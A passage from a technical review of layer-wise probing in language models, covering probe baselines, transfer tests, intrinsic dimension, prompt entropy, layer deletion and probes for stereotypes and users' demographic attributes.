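- **Truth.** Marks and Tegmark had trained probes on true and false statements comparing numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 0.97 and the text classifier 0.49, so $U = (0.97 - 0.49)/(1 - 0.49) = 0.94$.
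- **A user's gender.** Chen and colleagues had trained probes to read it from conversations with Llama-2-Chat. The probe scored 0.94 and the text classifier 0.92, so $U = (0.94 - 0.92)/(1 - 0.92) = 0.25$. Garg gets 0.27 from unrounded figures.

The raw scores differ by only three points, but they support very different conclusions. Garg's reanalysis covers several other well-known probes. The scores for places are $R^2$ and the rest are accuracies:

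| Property | Floor | Probe | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places around the world, Llama 2 70B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location of places in New York City, Llama 2 70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello square, "mine" or "theirs", linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Othello square, black or white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
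| User's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

The spelling of a place name gives some information about its location, but the probes for world places do much better than spelling alone. In New York City, where names often contain a borough or a number, the probe barely beats a classifier that uses only spelling. For Othello, the baseline comes from a record of who placed each disc, ignoring the flips that later change its colour. Only the probe for "mine" and "theirs" gives clear evidence that the model tracks the flips.

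For the four user attributes, each of these probe scores lies within the 95% confidence interval of its floor. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes for steering the model, and all of those scored below the floor. The normalised scores are unstable here because the headroom is small. The interval for the gender floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, which would put $U$ anywhere from 0.45 down to zero. In such cases, Garg recommends comparing the raw scores.

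The floors are high because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, which makes the attribute visible in the text by design. Garg stresses that these scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user. A score of 0.94 could come from a model that represents the user in detail or from one that only encodes a few telltale words. Telling these apart would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

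The floor and ceiling are both approximate. A stronger text classifier could raise the floor and lower $U$, and a ceiling of 1 may be too high, which would make $U$ too low. The floor also depends on what a classifier can learn from the training texts. In Leung's adjective test, a classifier that counts words would have no information about "glorious" if the word never appeared in training, so the floor would be near 0.50. The layer-0 probe would then get a normalised score near 1, because the model's embeddings already contain information about the word. A sweep therefore needs a layer-0 baseline as well as a text-only floor.

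The floor is the same at every layer in a sweep because the text doesn't change. Normalising the scores therefore doesn't move the peak, but it can move the onset. If the floor is 0.92, an early layer that scores 0.85 is far above chance but gives no evidence of anything beyond wording.

### Transfer to new wording

Another check, used with the truth probes, is to freeze a probe and test it on texts worded differently from its training set. Garg's text classifier reached 0.99 within the "larger than" dataset and 0.97 within "smaller than", so a high probe score within either dataset is little evidence that the probe detects truth. On the translations, the same kind of classifier dropped to chance while the probes stayed at 0.97. The cues in the number statements didn't help there, so the probes must have learned something else.

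A failed transfer can also indicate what a classifier or probe learned. When Garg trained the text classifier on "larger than" and tested it on "smaller than", its accuracy was 0.00. It had presumably learned which number comes first in a true statement, a rule that is always wrong when the comparison is reversed. The published probe for Llama 2 13B scored 0.07 on the same test, which suggests it relied on a similar rule. The probe for the 70B model scored 0.55, close to chance. Normalised scores are meaningless when the floor is this far below chance, so Garg compares the accuracies directly.

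However, a classifier's score can also drop because the new text is harder to classify. For users' gender, the text classifier scores 0.95 on conversations written by GPT-3.5, but only 0.76 when it is trained on those and tested on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. A classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scores 0.77, so almost all of the drop for gender comes from the second set being harder, not from the change of author. The same comparison gives a larger drop for age, from 0.93 to 0.88, and for socioeconomic status, from 0.97 to 0.90. Garg concludes from drops like these that some of the cues are the writing style of the model that produced the text, which fits the results for age and socioeconomic status better than the result for gender.

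Formatting can affect a probe's score as much as wording does. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers injected perturbations into networks and trained linear probes to read out information about the perturbations. In networks with random weights, frozen probes scored 20.6% to 28.9% on new numbered text, but only 11.1% to 12.2% on the same text without the numbering. The paper warns that such a failure doesn't prove the information is missing, since a new probe might still recover it.

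### Transfer to other layers

Shou and Guan applied their probes to different layers instead of different texts. They had Gemini write 200 pairs of short scenarios for each of four factors: jealousy, a rival's superiority, the personal relevance of the contest and, as a placebo, the day of the week. The scenarios in each pair shared their setting and sentence structure and differed only in the factor. At each layer, the score was the share of held-out pairs in which the scenario with the factor lay further along the probe's direction.

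Shou and Guan suspect that the early probes for Gemma 3 12B and 27B relied on sentence length, because those probes transferred badly to later layers. This is plausible, because a probe only has to rank two scenarios, and length alone would be enough if the scenarios with the factor were usually a little longer.

But failed transfer is weak evidence for it. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, the projection of a later layer $m$ onto an early direction $w$ is

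$$w \cdot x^{(m)} = w \cdot x^{(\ell)} + w \cdot \big(\text{everything added between layers } \ell \text{ and } m\big).$$

Suppose scenarios with the factor average +1 on the early direction and those without it average −1, and both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probe then ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly. If the later layers add unrelated variation along the same direction, independently for each scenario and with a standard deviation of 5, the probe ranks only 61% correctly. The early signal is still there, so the lower score doesn't show that it was superficial.

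The model may also re-encode the same content in a new direction. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares steering directions for the same concept at different layers of four models. Their cosine similarity is about 0.5 when they are two layers apart and close to that of random directions when they are eight layers apart, although the relationships between different concepts within a layer stay much the same from layer to layer. One exception is the direction for a risk-taking persona, which keeps a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers.

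*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that probes for a model's preferences divided its layers into two blocks, layers 2 to 17 and layers 29 to 59. Probes trained on one layer in the later block worked well on the others in that block, but probes transferred poorly between blocks, and the probe directions in the two blocks were nearly at right angles. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found a sharper break. Probes for the state of a puzzle failed on all later layers when trained on layers 1 to 3, but transferred almost perfectly among layers 4 to 7. These results show where a representation becomes stable, but not whether the earlier one was spurious.

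An early peak is not suspicious in itself either, since a concept can have several peaks. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) measures how well a concept's two classes separate across a model's depth, divides the depth into regions around each peak, and finds an average of 2.2 regions per concept and model. According to *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a concept's direction may still be rotating at the layer where the classes separate best, so a probe from that layer could transfer badly even if it had detected the right concept.

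Shou and Guan's experiment has a further problem in the late layers. They probed the token just before the model's answer, "High" or "Low", and kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly. A probe in the last layers could therefore score near 100% by detecting which word the model is about to produce. If an early probe had found a genuine representation of the rival's success, there would be no reason to expect its direction to match the direction for that word.

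Other tests would be more decisive. Always picking the longer scenario would show the minimum accuracy that length alone can explain, and rewriting the pairs to equal length would show whether the early probe still works at its own layer. The weekday placebo can help test whether poor transfer to later layers is evidence of superficial cues. The text says either "Tuesday" or "Thursday", so it is clear what a weekday probe should detect at any layer. If an accurate early weekday probe also fails on later layers, poor transfer can't be a sign that the other early probes relied on superficial cues.

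## Where abstraction emerges, measured without task probes

A probe curve covers only one labelled property in one collection of texts. Researchers have therefore used other methods to test whether abstraction in general emerges after the early layers. They have measured the geometry of activations on ordinary text, deleted and reordered layers, and compared texts that share a meaning with texts that share words. Most of this evidence suggests that the main change comes after the first few layers. The findings conflict on whether the middle layers are the best place to find meaning or one of the worst.

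### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe them locally. A crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two, because two coordinates specify any position on the sheet. Activation vectors with thousands of coordinates may likewise lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions.

One way to estimate this number uses only distances. For each point $i$, let $\mu_i$ be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly at that scale and have dimension $d$, then

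$$P(\mu_i > m) = m^{-d}, \qquad \hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of points and $\hat d$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate. On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. In ten dimensions this happens for only one point in 1,024, because doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 1,024 and the larger ball almost always contains another point.

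In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) applied this estimate mainly to transformers trained on proteins and images, averaging the vectors over each sequence. In their largest protein model, the dimension rises to about 32 in roughly the first third of the layers, then falls to between 5 and 7 and stays there for more than half of the model. They also measured the share of a protein's nearest neighbours that were distant relatives, with a similar structure but a very different sequence. This share grows during the peak, reaches about 0.8 on the low plateau and drops to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. Image models showed a similar pattern, with neighbours most often in the same category about 40% of the way through the model. For language they had only a preliminary result: in Llama 2 70B, sentences with the same sentiment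 were most often neighbours where the dimension reached its first low point after the initial peak.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measured intrinsic dimension in five models of 32 layers each, using the last token of 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed web corpus. The vectors have 4,096 coordinates, but their intrinsic dimension is in the tens. In four models it is high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20, a relative depth of about 0.2 to 0.6. In the fifth, Meta's OPT, the peak runs from about layer 17 to layer 23. The dimension stays low in every layer when the words are shuffled, and untrained models have no peak, so the peak depends on something the models learned about language.

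The dimension alone doesn't show what the models are computing at the peak, so Cheng and colleagues used probes to interpret it. Probe accuracy at recovering a sentence's length declines sharply around the start of the peak. Accuracy at detecting swapped words, incoherent sentences, implausibly ordered events, sentiment and toxicity levels off within it. OPT provides the best evidence that the peak and this leveling off are connected, rather than both happening to fall in the middle of most models. Its peak comes ten layers later than in the other models, and its probe accuracy also levels off later.

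A second comparison needs no labels. Cheng and colleagues took each passage's nearest neighbour in one set of vectors, $A$, and looked up its rank among the passage's neighbours in another set, $B$:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i,j \,:\, r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}.$$

Here $r^A_{ij}=1$ means that $j$ is the nearest neighbour of $i$ in $A$, and $r^B_{ij}$ is the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in $B$. The result is near 0 if nearest neighbours in $A$ are also close in $B$, and near 1 if distances in $A$ carry no information about distances in $B$. Within a model, neighbours at the peak are mostly not neighbours in the first layer. With last-token vectors, that largely means the model no longer groups passages by their final word. But the peak layers of different models predict each other well. Models with different training data and tokenizers therefore arrange the same passages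 similarly, which is hard to explain by the researcher's choice of labels.

They also found that models with an earlier peak tend to predict the next word better. The Spearman correlation between the peak's onset and the model's average surprisal is 0.65, based on 15 points from five models and three corpora. Three of the points come from OPT, whose peak is unusually late, so one model could account for much of the correlation.

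Valeriani and colleagues find meaning where the dimension is low, while Cheng and colleagues find it where the dimension is high. Cheng and colleagues note that they used the last token instead of an average, and trained classifiers instead of nearest neighbours. The second difference could matter a great deal. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 30 unrelated coordinates each vary with a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe can ignore the 30 and classify every point correctly. For nearest neighbours, the unrelated coordinates add about 60 to the squared distance between two points, with a standard deviation of about 15, while belonging to different classes adds only 4. A point's neighbours would then be a poor guide to its class until the model had removed most of the unrelated variation. On this reading, meaning becomes linearly readable while the dimension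 is high and starts to dominate distances as the dimension falls.

Brain recordings provide a test that uses neither kind of label. Researchers can record a person's brain activity as they listen to a story, then train a regression to predict that activity from a model's activations on the same words. Middle layers usually give the best predictions. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) found that the layers that predict brain activity well also have high intrinsic dimension. As training continues, the first phase, in which the model composes its input, takes up fewer layers.

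### Prompt entropy

Intrinsic dimension describes how passages differ from one another. Prompt entropy describes how the tokens inside one passage differ. Put the token vectors of a text at one layer into the rows of a matrix $Z$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, the table of dot products between all pairs of tokens. The usual version of the entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

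The entropy is 0 if every token vector points in the same direction, because only one eigenvalue is non-zero. It reaches its maximum, $\log n$, if the $n$ vectors have equal length and are all at right angles to each other.

Entropy can dip in the middle of a model while intrinsic dimension peaks there. If a model put the same summary of a passage at every token, the entropy of each passage would be zero, but the summaries could still differ from one another in many ways across passages, giving a high intrinsic dimension.

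In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that entropy dips in the middle layers of Pythia, a family of open models trained to predict the next token. BERT's entropy stays high at every layer, and the curve is flatter in Mamba, a state-space model that processes text without attention. The dip in Pythia deepens with training and model size. Repeating tokens in the input lowers entropy most in the middle layers, while random tokens raise it most in the first few. Skean and colleagues conclude that the middle layers compress the input, keeping what matters and filtering out noise.

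The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. For example, if 20 tokens have vectors at right angles, all of length 1, the entropy is 3.0. If one of those vectors instead has length 20, the entropy drops to 0.32, although no vector has changed direction. A dip could therefore come from a single token with very large activations.

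Skean and colleagues also tested how useful each layer is in practice. They took text vectors from every layer of Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT and several related models, and used them for 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), including classification, clustering, and reranking (sorting candidate texts by relevance). On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

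Skean and colleagues attribute this to next-token prediction, which they say forces a model to compress information in the middle layers and then unpack what it needs for the output. They report that four image transformers trained in other ways improve steadily up to the last layer, whereas AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, does best in the middle and has an entropy dip there. But the intermediate layers of BERT and Mamba also beat the final layer, without a strong dip, so compression can't be the whole reason for the gain. They also mention a simpler reason, that the last layer specialises in the training task, which applies to BERT as much as to Pythia.

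### Deleting and swapping layers

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied what layers do by deleting single layers or swapping two adjacent ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original next-token prediction accuracy. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic in every model, and changes to the last layers often did serious damage, but the models tolerated both kinds of change well in the middle layers. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some of their work can happen in either order.

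Combining this with other measurements in five model families, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | The model joins tokens into words and names | Attention mostly goes to nearby tokens, and deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | It builds features that depend on context | Probe accuracy rises, with little progress on the next token |
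| Prediction ensembling | It turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | It removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens dominate the last few layers |

The second stage is the most relevant to abstraction. Lad and colleagues used linear probes to test whether a word, such as "bank", had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. When they applied the model's output step to the same middle layers, the predictions were still very uncertain. So the model seems to represent a word's meaning in context well before its prediction of the next word becomes confident.

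The deletions are weaker evidence about abstraction. They measure the effect on next-token prediction, which can be small either because other layers do similar work or because the deleted layer did little. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported an earlier deletion experiment in which only the first layer was crucial and removing any other barely affected performance. This argues against a single middle layer that turns words into meaning, because removing that layer should greatly reduce performance.

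Lad and colleagues caution that the stages overlap, even within one layer, and that individual tokens may follow a different path. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open models. When a curve jumps from one layer to the next, the following layer may therefore partly cancel the change.

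### Concepts shared across languages

Translation separates meaning from wording more cleanly than most tests, because "flower" and "fleur" mean the same thing but are different tokens. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 models prompts for tasks such as translating a French word into Chinese, and applied the output step at every layer to get word probabilities. In the middle layers, the English word for the concept was often more probable than the Chinese one, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became more probable only towards the end. They suggest that the middle layers use a space of concepts that is closer to English than to other languages.

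An English word in the readout could also mean that the model translates through English. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas et al., 2025) tested this with activation patching between translation prompts. Patching could change the concept being translated while keeping the output language, or change the language while keeping the concept. Translation improved when the researchers patched in a concept's activations averaged over several languages. If each language had its own separate representation, the average should have been a poor substitute for any of them.

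This is some of the best evidence for abstraction in the middle layers, because the intervention shows that the model can use the shared representation. But most of the concepts were simple ones with a common word in every language, so the result may not extend to whole sentences or to concepts that languages divide up differently.

### How much shared wording still matters

A model can represent meaning in its middle layers and still represent wording alongside it. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested which of the two has more influence on the similarity between texts. Each test item has three sentences:

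- **Anchor:** "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- **Paraphrase:** "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- **Distractor:** "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

The distractor differs from the anchor by one word but describes a different scene. At each layer, the researchers turned every sentence into one vector, scaled it to length 1 and measured the distances. The layer passes if the anchor and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

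$$d(a,p) < \min\{d(a,d),\, d(p,d)\}.$$

If the three distances came in random order, a layer would pass a third of the time. Early layers can do much worse. At layer 0, the averages for the anchor and distractor differ only by the embeddings of "inside" and "outside", so they are almost certain to be close.

Rizwan and colleagues ran the test on versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and on two models trained to produce text embeddings. Failures became less common in the later layers but occurred at every depth. With averaged vectors, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers before recovering, while with the last token it stayed flat or rose slowly over those layers. The embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor changed the person or place in a statement, but still struggled when it changed an attribute or a relation, as in the motorcycle example.

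Rizwan and colleagues then measured wording and meaning separately. For wording, they trained a linear map at each layer to identify the current token. The map did very well in the earliest layers, worst around the middle, somewhat better after that, and worse again near the output. Cheng and colleagues found a similar dip and recovery when they probed for whether a sentence contained particular words. For meaning, Rizwan and colleagues used tasks from MTEB, the benchmark Skean and colleagues also used. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity improved at first, fell in the middle and recovered near the top. The embedding models' scores instead levelled off or improved slowly in the middle, then rose sharply. The best layers were usually among the last few, though not always the very last.

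Word identity and meaning are therefore both weak at 40% to 60% of the depth, where prompt entropy is also lowest. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the most compressed representations don't carry the most meaning, and that the strongest ones form later, as entropy rises again. Low entropy may not cause the weakness, since one of the embedding models has a similar weak region even though its entropy is nearly constant.

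### Why the studies disagree

These results conflict directly with those of Skean and colleagues, who place the best layers near the middle. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, November 2026) helps narrow down the reasons. Odonnat and colleagues trained linear classifiers on nine recent models for 24 classification tasks in 31 languages.

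| Study | Models | Test | Depth that does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT and related models | 32 MTEB tasks | Often near the middle |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, two embedding models | Triplets and MTEB tasks | Usually the last few layers |
| Odonnat and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 3 | 24 classification tasks | 50% to 70% |

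The choice of tasks explains part of the conflict. Skean and colleagues averaged over classification, clustering and reranking, and Rizwan and colleagues found no dip in the middle layers for clustering or reranking. But in the Rizwan data, reranking scores were flat across layers and clustering scores generally improved with depth, so including more of those tasks would hide the dip without creating a peak in the middle layers.

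The choice of model matters too. An embedding model is trained to put meaning into its output, so good scores near the end are expected, much as in the image networks that Alain and Bengio probed. But this can't explain the results for ordinary Llama and Gemma models. Odonnat and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, as Rizwan and colleagues did, and found that the best depth for the Gemma 3 family was near 50%, in the middle of the supposed valley.

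Averaging instead of taking the last token is also not enough, because Rizwan and colleagues tried both and neither gave a peak in the middle. A likelier cause is the scale of the vectors that go into the average. Odonnat and colleagues left out special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, and compared several points inside each layer. The best was the normalised copy of the residual stream that the layer feeds to its MLP. Normalisation brings all tokens to a similar length and then rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. These are some of their average accuracies, in per cent:

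| Model | Last layer, residual stream | 60% depth, residual stream | 60% depth, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |

In the smallest Llama model, vectors from 60% depth perform worse than those from the last layer when taken from the residual stream, but better after normalisation. Because the normalised vector is computed directly from the residual stream, the difference must come from how easily a classifier can use the averaged vectors, not from new computation by the model. Rizwan and colleagues also normalised, but only after averaging, when a few very long token vectors could already have dominated the result. Such vectors would also lower the prompt entropy, so they could explain why performance and entropy dip at the same depth. Nobody seems to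 have tested this directly, but rerunning the triplets with each token vector normalised before averaging would test it.

Accuracy can also dip when a task is easier for a probe that can tell which word it is reading. To check their result on single words, Rizwan and colleagues trained probes to pick a word's meaning from the 1,000 most common senses in a corpus. Accuracy dipped in the middle of Gemma 3 12B, whereas the word-meaning probes of Lad and colleagues peaked there. Knowing that the word is "bank" rules out nearly all of the 1,000 senses, so a probe loses accuracy when information about the word's identity fades. The task used by Lad and colleagues has two sentences containing the same word, so knowing the word gives no clue to the answer.

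Fading word identity can't explain the dip on the triplets, because shared words point to the wrong answer in that test and losing them should help. Either the vectors still reflect wording in a form that the token probe missed, or the scale problem distorts the distances. Until someone separates these explanations, the middle-layer valley is better established for distances between averaged vectors than for meaning in general.

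### A point, a band or a property of the concept

Abstraction seems to emerge across a band of layers. No experiment has found a single layer where it emerges, and the mild effect of deleting middle layers suggests that there isn't one. In most of the models that Cheng and colleagues studied, the band begins about a fifth of the way through the layers, and classifier performance on the tested properties levels off by about 60% of the depth. The band starts much later in OPT, a model of the same size.

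Within the band, the layer where a concept becomes readable depends heavily on the concept, as the sweeps for city locations and coin flips showed. General measures such as intrinsic dimension average over everything in a passage, so they can indicate the layer where a model starts to organise text by more than its words, but not the layer where it represents a particular concept.

The layer where abstraction emerges also depends on how strictly one defines abstraction. A linear probe needs only one direction that follows the meaning, and for many properties models have one by the middle layers. The triplet test is stricter because meaning must outweigh wording in the vector as a whole. Models come closest to passing it in later layers, but even those trained for semantic similarity often fail it on Rizwan and colleagues' harder sentences.

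## Where stereotypes and demographic attributes can be read

Studies of bias in language models often report the layers at which "gender" or "bias" is easiest to read, but a probe in these studies may predict any of three things. A demographic attribute is a group that a person belongs to, such as women or older adults. A stereotype association links a group to a trait, role or behaviour. A stereotyped answer is a model output that follows such a link. These three need not become readable at the same depth.

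### Three targets

Suppose a user writes "I'm a woman and I have a question." The word "woman" states the attribute, so a probe on that token can read it at layer 0. A probe on the last token can succeed only after attention has carried the information there, which may take just a few layers.

Suppose the user writes "I work as a nurse." The sentence doesn't state a gender, so a probe can predict "woman" only if the model's vectors link nurses with women. The embedding of a common word like "nurse" may already contain this link, much as the embedding of "Amelia" reflects that it is usually a woman's name. If the user describes the job without naming it, the model has to combine several words first, so the association should become readable only in later layers.

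For the third target, suppose a text mentions a girl and a boy, and the question is who is bad at maths. A probe that predicts whether the model will answer "the girl" needs activations that combine information from the text, the question and the answer options, so it will probably work best at the last token and in later layers.

An association in a model's vectors doesn't guarantee a stereotyped answer. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026), in *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*, compared the two for seven categories of stereotypes about women. The correlation was 0.55 in Llama-2-7b-Chat and 0.39 in BERT, where it fell just short of statistical significance.

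### StereoSet, BBQ and MBBQ

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) defines a stereotype as "an over-generalized belief about a particular group of people". Its benchmark covers gender, profession, race and religion, and has 16,995 items according to *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025). Each item offers a stereotypical option, an anti-stereotypical one and an unrelated one, which checks whether the model prefers sensible text at all. One item introduces a man as an Arab from the Middle East, and the options are that he is probably a terrorist, that he is a pacifist, and that "my dog wants a walk". Some items ask the model to fill a blank within a sentence, and others ask it to rank whole sentences as continuations (Öztürk et al., 2023, *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?*).

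StereoSet measures which option a model prefers. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) points out that this doesn't show where the bias is inside the model. Researchers can train probes on StereoSet's sentences, but the wording may give away the label. A probe that separates "terrorist" from "pacifist" could be detecting hostile words rather than a link between a group and a trait.

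The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) tests answers to multiple-choice questions. *Fairness Mediator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 58,492 examples covering nine attributes, including age, disability, religion and physical appearance. Each question has a context and three options, two naming different groups and one saying "Unknown". The ambiguous version of the context gives too little information to answer, so "Unknown" is correct. The disambiguated version adds the missing information. Each question has a negative and a non-negative form, such as who is bad at maths and who is good at it.

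BBQ has one bias score for each kind of context:

$$s_{\mathrm{DIS}} = 2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}} - 1, \qquad s_{\mathrm{AMB}} = (1 - \mathrm{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}} - 1\right).$$

Here $n_{\text{not unknown}}$ is the number of answers that name a group, and $n_{\text{biased}}$ is the number of those that match the stereotype. Suppose a model names a group in 40 of 100 ambiguous questions, and 30 of those 40 answers match the stereotype. The bracket is 0.5, accuracy is 60%, and $s_{\mathrm{AMB}}$ is 0.2. A score of 0 means no overall lean, and a negative score means the answers lean against the stereotype.

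In the paired questions, "the girl" is the stereotyped answer to one form but not the other, so a probe for stereotyped answers can't succeed just by detecting which group the answer names.

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses MBBQ, a multilingual version of BBQ. It turns each example into two inputs, one meant to produce the correct answer and one meant to elicit a stereotyped answer. It also compares the layers where a probe reads stereotypes best with the layers that most influence the output.

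### Attributes in ordinary writing

In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) ran an early layer-by-layer test for demographic attributes in versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, both relatives of BERT. They used product reviews whose writers had given their age and gender, and posts from Facebook, Reddit and a fitness site labelled with the writer's gender. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of all ordinary tokens and trained a small neural network with one hidden layer to predict the attribute from the average.

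Higher layers tended to score better, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In the base version of DeBERTa v3, lower layers often scored better. For comparison, scores for judging whether a sentence is grammatical changed much more with depth. Lauscher and colleagues conclude that demographic information is less localised than grammatical information.

Scores varied widely with the kind of text. In the last layer of RoBERTa large, the F1 score for predicting the writer's gender was 81% for Facebook posts by public figures and 57% for posts by members of Congress. Lauscher and colleagues suggest that formal writing reveals less about the writer. But women wrote about two thirds of the public figures' posts and a quarter of the Congress members' posts, so the two scores aren't directly comparable without a baseline for guessing.

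*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), a more recent study of real conversations, also found weak signals. It probed every layer of Gemma and Llama models on two collections of chats, with no participant's chats in both the training and test sets. For nearly all the datasets, the probes beat random and majority baselines in some of the later layers, but macro-F1 reached only about 0.4 with all classes included.

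By contrast, *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that probe accuracy peaked early in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Probes distinguished two gender-associated writing styles with 98.8% accuracy at layer 5. Probes for the gender of the name at the end of a message also peaked at layer 5, with 71.7% accuracy. Style and names are both surface features of the text, so an early peak makes sense.

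### Attributes in purpose-written conversations

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a chat interface that shows what the model seems to have inferred about its user. They probed Llama-2-Chat 13B for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, using conversations written by language models playing users. They appended "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to each conversation and probed the last token.

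Accuracy generally rose with depth, and the best layers reached 94% to 98%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up information from the raw text. But the probes are applied to the final token, which is "is" in every conversation, so accuracy would rise from chance even if a single word in each conversation gave away the answer.

Garg's text-only baselines showed that the conversations did contain such clues. Garg also found that a classifier given only the user's messages does as well as one given the whole conversation, so the clues are in what the simulated user writes.

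Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the last token of the user's final message, without the added sentence. These were slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96%, but worked better for steering. The researchers added each probe's direction to the activations at layers 20 to 29 of 40 and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers changed to suit the chosen kind of user. Steering succeeded on about 117 of 120 questions with the second set and about 105 with the first. In one case, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers steered it toward a user of low socioeconomic status, it claimed that no direct flights were available.

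Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that these conversations show the attribute mostly through stereotypes, so a probe trained on them learns the attribute and the stereotypes together. To separate the two, they trained probes only on short introductions that either state the user's group, such as "Hello, I'm a 16-year-old", or give no information. They used the same added sentence as Chen and colleagues.

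Accuracy reached 100% in the first half of the layers in all three models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). This is unsurprising because the introductions name the group outright, and a classifier given only the words could probably do about as well. Once accuracy reaches 100%, it also can't show which of the remaining layers is best.

In the more informative test, these probes were applied to conversations in which the user never says which group they belong to. Over six rounds, the simulated user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypically linked to a group. The probe readings were averaged over each model's last five layers. In Gemma, the probe predicted "Asian" in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian topics. In Llama, it did so in 0% and 24.6%, respectively.

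The models' answers showed much less of this. When the user asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. Indirect requests sometimes revealed the association. For example, after a conversation with stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote a story about the user's cultural festival that featured Korean street food and K-pop.

The probes were less reliable in long conversations than in the introductions they were trained on. Even with neutral topics, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child". Comparing stereotyped conversations with neutral ones corrects for some of this drift, but not for a probe that reacts differently to different topics for unrelated reasons.

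Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to undo the effect by steering at layers 20 to 29 of 32 in Llama and OLMo and layers 30 to 39 of 42 in Gemma. When the user had stated a group and then brought up another group's stereotypes, steering towards the stated group worked well. When the user had stated no group, steering towards "no information" made the answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often. An accurate probe for whether a user has given any information therefore may not provide a direction that removes the stereotype.

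### From stated attributes to names and jobs

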